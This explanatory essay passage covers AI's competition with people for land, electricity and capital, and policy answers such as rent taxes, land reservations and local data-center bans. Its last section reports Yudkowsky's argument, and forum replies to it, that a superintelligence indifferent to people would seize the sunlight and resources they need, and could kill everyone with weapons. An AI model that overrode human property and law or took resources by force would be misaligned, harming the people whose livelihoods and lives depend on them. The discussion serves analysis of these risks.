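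The effect on bills varies by place. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to set how much power plants are paid to be available in future years. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, and reached $333 for 2027–28, when a price cap stopped it from going higher. According to PJM's independent market monitor, data centers, including some that utilities only expect, account for $23.1 billion of the cost of the three auctions covering 2025–26 through 2027–28. That is about $115 a year for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it directly.

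However, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley found in 2025 that, across the country, states where electricity demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024 generally had smaller price increases. Much of a bill pays for wires and power plants that already exist, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share, but only while the grid has spare capacity. In PJM, demand has grown faster than companies can build and connect power plants.

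New supply can end PJM's shortage because companies can build more gas turbines, solar farms and reactors, even if it takes years. The same is true of memory chips. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that AI demand has raised input prices over the past two years and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result. Memory makers can respond by building factories, an option that doesn't exist for a mineral whose deposits have run out.

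### Why food needs so much land

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Eight billion people therefore run on about 800 gigawatts. Data centers averaged about 47 gigawatts in 2024, or 6% of that. If companies added 50 gigawatts every year, data centers would use as much power as all human bodies in about 15 years.

This comparison greatly understates what people need, because farming turns very little of the sunlight on a field into food. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person. Averaged over day and night, that half acre receives about 400 kilowatts of sunlight, about 4,000 times what a person's body uses. Crops turn only around 1% of sunlight into growth, and they grow for only part of the year. People can't eat most of the plant, and they feed much of the harvest to animals. Pasture takes up about twice as much land as crops do.

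A solar farm on the same half acre would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, enough for ten B200s. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for about $9,000 a year, while half an acre of American corn brings in less than $500. Panels cost much more than seed, but solar developers can still often outbid farmers for land.

AI needs so little land that it has not raised food prices. Supplying 50 gigawatts entirely from solar would take about 1.2 million acres, or 0.3% of US cropland. The AI Buildout Tracker attributes a count of 4,925 data centers, operating or under construction, to the American Farm Bureau. Even if each covered 200 acres, which most don't, they would take up about 0.1% of US farmland. By comparison, American farmers use around 30 million acres to grow corn for car fuel.

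Solar panels also work in deserts, where crops don't grow. At the same output per acre, the Sahara could supply about 95,000 gigawatts, more than 100 times the power of all human bodies. That would postpone competition for farmland, but perhaps not for long. If AI's energy use started at 50 gigawatts and doubled every two years, it would exceed what the Sahara could supply after 11 doublings, or about 22 years, and the land model of the previous section would begin to apply. Demand may not grow that fast for that long, however, and nuclear power would need much less land.

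### Whether data centers take capital from other industries

Data centers may already be competing with workers for capital. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on data centers comes at the expense of other investment. He takes his figures from a September 2026 Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, on typical estimates, employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of capital per worker, so $8.2 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

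Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere. He expects the weaker demand for labor to push down wages rather than put ten million people out of work.

Krugman says he is following Ricardo, who in 1821 added a chapter on machinery to the book where he had set out comparative advantage. Ricardo imagined an employer who moves half his workers from producing food and other necessities to building a machine. The next year the employer has the machine but fewer goods to pay wages with, so he hires fewer people.

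Wages would fall less than the figure of ten million jobs might suggest. At $700,000 of capital each, about 160 million workers have $112 trillion in total. Taking the full $10 trillion from that would leave everyone else with about 9% less capital. In a formula like Barnett's, with capital's share at 0.3, wages would then fall by about 3%. That would hurt, but wages would remain far above subsistence. The $112 trillion also includes homes and roads, so some of the displaced investment would not have employed many people either.

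There is evidence against full displacement. A year earlier, Krugman himself thought that the data center boom was probably keeping the United States out of a recession (quoted in Goddard 2025, *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?*). New spending adds to the economy when workers and factories would otherwise sit idle. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in computing equipment and software, Fortune (2025) reported. But he also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led to growth elsewhere, perhaps making up about half of the difference, which would mean that displacement was large but incomplete.

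Data centers would take capital from others mainly by raising interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use a model to estimate that the AI boom raises the risk-free rate by about half a percentage point. That is a modest increase given that the five largest companies' investment could reach 19% of US private fixed investment in 2027, a figure that Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* takes from the same paper. If lenders passed on the half point in full, a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 at 6% would cost about $98 more a month.

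Higher rates also slow AI down. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that investors now want returns of 15% to 16% to buy bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, while the company pays 7% on most of its existing debt. Unlike land, capital can grow as people save more and companies reinvest their profits. How much of the new capital goes to housing and other industries will depend on whether investors still expect higher returns from AI.

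## Whether ownership and law would keep people supplied

Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages, not welfare, because people may have other income even if their wages no longer buy enough food. Whether that income is enough depends on what they own and what governments give them.

### What people would have to own

In the land example, where rents rise about 63-fold, a worker who owns one acre can grow food on half of it and rent out the other half for about five times their old wage. A neighbor who owns no land can't afford the half acre they need.

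Shares in companies protect people less well than land does. Investors have multiplied capital 100-fold, so each unit earns only 63% of what it did, and that income rents a hundredth as much land as before. Someone who spends all their dividends therefore falls behind rents, just as a worker does. To keep up, they would have to reinvest enough for their holding to grow with the economy, or own companies that hold land or something else rivals can't reproduce.

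Tabarrok is more optimistic because he expects people to own the AI and to spend the gains on things people can make. When engines made people richer, they mostly spent the extra money on things horses couldn't provide. He thinks AI will shift spending toward whatever is hardest to automate. Google has made research much easier, but few people spend much of what they gained from it on Google itself. They spend it on restaurants and health care. He can imagine this failing if, for example, people come to live mostly in virtual reality and spend their money on status goods that only AI can make.

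Tabarrok treats people as one group, but they own very different amounts. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Someone with no land or shares gets none of the gains directly and depends on owners wanting to hire them.

In the land example, growing everyone's food requires half the land. Land earns 10% of all income, so renting that half costs 5% of all income. For people to buy their food with wages, owners would have to spend at least that much on human work, and the money would have to reach nearly everyone. The 4.5% minimum that Albrecht calculated falls just short, although he did not mean it as a forecast.

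### Taxing rent

Korinek and Stiglitz show that governments could compensate workers by taxing the rent from fixed inputs such as land. A tax on factories leads investors to build fewer of them, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Landowners still earn the most by renting to the highest bidder, whatever share of the rent the government takes. The tax therefore doesn't reduce output, and in principle AI can leave everyone at least as well off as before.

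In the land example, AI cuts wages by 37%, and a tax of about 3.5% on land rent would make up the difference. But the tax would restore the old wage only as measured in output, and that wage is far too little to rent half an acre at the new price.

If the government instead took half of all rent and paid it out equally, each person could always afford half of an equal share of the land, which in the example is the half acre they need. If rents doubled, the payments would double too, whereas a basic income fixed in dollars would buy half as much land. Landowners would still keep more than 30 times as much rent as before AI.

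The tax works this well only on things that nobody produces. Tax officials would have to separate the value of a site from the value of the data center on it, and a tax on electricity would discourage companies from building power plants. A government can tax only the land within its borders, and some of the workers whom AI replaces will live elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the politics, which they say may be even harder than the economics.

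They reject the objection that such payments interfere with the free market, because they see redistribution as a substitute for missing insurance. If people could have bought insurance against AI before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now owe the losers money under contract. Nobody sold that insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something no one has invented yet.

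### Land that people may not sell

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest stronger protection for people in a future where AI systems act for themselves and nobody owns them. People start out owning some of the scarce land and energy. If the law bars them from selling these to AI entities, they can keep using them however high the price rises. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation". Because energy gets used up, the law would have to give people permanent rights to a supply of it. Alternatively, governments could pay people an income and adjust it regularly to keep pace with land and energy prices.

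The ban is needed because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than AI entities, and so more willing to trade future income for money now. AI entities may also earn more from the same land, which would let them outbid any human buyer. A seller might live well for decades on the price of half an acre. But if they spend the money, their children inherit nothing, and if they invest it in machines, their income falls behind rents, like any other shareholder's.

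The United States began removing such protection from tribal reservations in 1887, when Congress started to divide them into individual plots that the owners could eventually sell. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres. The government had opened much of this land to settlers as "surplus", but many owners also sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

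A ban on land sales would not help people who own no land. Governments would first have to give them some, or pay them from a tax on rent.

### Limits on data centers

In the 2026 foreword to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith describes his essay as a case for limiting data centers. He wants laws that keep AI from taking too much of the land and energy people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. Such a law would create a producer-specific constraint even if chips became plentiful. It would hold down rents and power prices, and it would slow the fall in the ceiling on wages by keeping compute scarce.

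By Barnett's formula, if the law reserved half of all land for people, the rest of the economy would lose only about 7% of its output, because land's share of output is just 10%. The loss would be much larger if AI's owners found it hard to replace land with other inputs.

Smith expects most governments to act if lives are at stake, by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. He can imagine a few owners overthrowing governments with armies of robots, but considers it unlikely. He writes that societies "seem not to allow" an outcome in which a few people own everything and the rest die.

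Smith's own examples of the Colorado River and colonial India make this less reassuring, because both places had governments. Water law in the western United States generally favors whoever used the water first, which gives many farms a stronger claim than growing cities have. India's colonial government answered to London rather than to the people who were starving, and it let merchants keep exporting grain during the famine of 1876–78. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a working democracy. Smith's confidence therefore seems reasonable about starvation where the people at risk can vote, though voters along the Colorado have still faced water shortages.

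### The local votes of November 2026

American voters have started to limit data centers, although nobody is going hungry because of them. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 local measures they decided in 10 states on November 3, 2026. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review requirement for certain developments.

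Some of these laws are small versions of what Smith proposes. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Four other Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Twenty-five megawatts can run about 12,500 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

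Competition for resources was a large part of what motivated voters. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and the local grid, as well as noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, as saying that utility bills and data centers come up almost every time he knocks on a door. It also describes a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a say in where companies build polluting facilities. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reports that when Gallup asked opponents of local data centers for their reasons, about half mentioned heavy use of resources. Water and energy each came up in 18% of answers.

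Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that opinion has also worsened nationally since January, including on energy costs, though many people are still unsure.

The votes are good evidence that people will use the law to protect their water and power supplies, but weaker evidence that the law will limit AI as a whole. If a town bans a data center, the developer can build it in the next county, and if both places are on the same grid, the town's residents may still pay more for electricity. Several of the measures were non-binding. According to Mahoney, more than half began as citizen initiatives, so they probably came from places where opposition was already strong. But Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so opposition isn't confined to those places.

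### If AI doesn't respect property

Taxes, reservations and zoning laws work only if governments can enforce them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposals assume AI entities won't use their powers to override property rights. They write that if the gap in intelligence grows too large, people may be no more able to control AI than a two-year-old is to enforce property rights against adults.

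Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence that doesn't care about people to take the resources they need to live. He argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He is answering people who think AI will leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources.

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The fact that Arnault can easily afford $77 doesn't give him a reason to pay it.

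Yudkowsky doesn't think people could earn the sunlight through trade either, which he likens to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would buy it only if he valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. Likewise, a superintelligence that didn't care about people would leave them the sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than anything the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He also doubts that AI would stop at a few gigawatts, because companies earn more from systems that keep pushing for better results.

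This is a different claim from the resource rebuttal, in which AI's owners pay the market price for land and energy. As Sherrinford pointed out, Ricardo's theorem doesn't cover seizure, because it assumes that each side can refuse to trade. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal could still use comparative advantage to decide who should make wine and who should make cloth, but the dictator would also decide whether the Portuguese benefited.

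Hendrickson's example of two growers shows how much depends on who owns the land and whether the law protects the owner. Suppose Adam's new technology could also grow 80 carrots on Betty's plot without taking up any of his time. He would then gain more from having her land than from trading with her. Trade gains him at most 10 carrots, because he can buy her 5 bananas for 10 carrots instead of giving up 20 to grow them himself.

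If Betty owns the plot, Adam might offer her 30 carrots in rent, which is more than she could make by farming, and both would gain. If she is a tenant, her landlord gets the 30 carrots and she loses her living, even though nobody has broken the law. A tax on the landlord's rent could compensate her. But if nobody enforces the law, Adam will take the plot whenever seizing it costs him less than 30 carrots, and there will be no rent to tax.

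Yudkowsky's example of the European settlers doesn't fully fit either case. Despite the seizures, Europeans and Native Americans traded extensively, especially in furs and deerskins, and wampum (beads made from shells) was legal currency in Massachusetts for a time. The United States also bought large tracts of land from tribes. So a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade. Defenders of the analogy reply that the trade was minor compared with what the settlers took, and that many of the deals were deceptive or forced. A tribe that expected to lose its land anyway was not free to refuse an offer in the way Ricardo's theorem requires.

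Yudkowsky's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and readers there disputed the Arnault comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and several thought an AI might likewise care about people a little. Others answered that this may not be enough, since an AI willing to pay $1 for someone's survival will let them die if it costs $2. Another reader thought the comparison should be with a man whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over, and who now asks for $77 a year to live on. Like this man, people would be asking to keep something they already have, and the reader thought Arnault might well grant such a request.

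Another critic objected that Yudkowsky shows only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee peaceful trade, not that trade would fail. The critic argued that people could fight back, so an AI would have to weigh what it would lose in a conflict against what it would have to pay them. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could build weapons that killed everyone before anyone had time to respond, and lose almost nothing by doing so.
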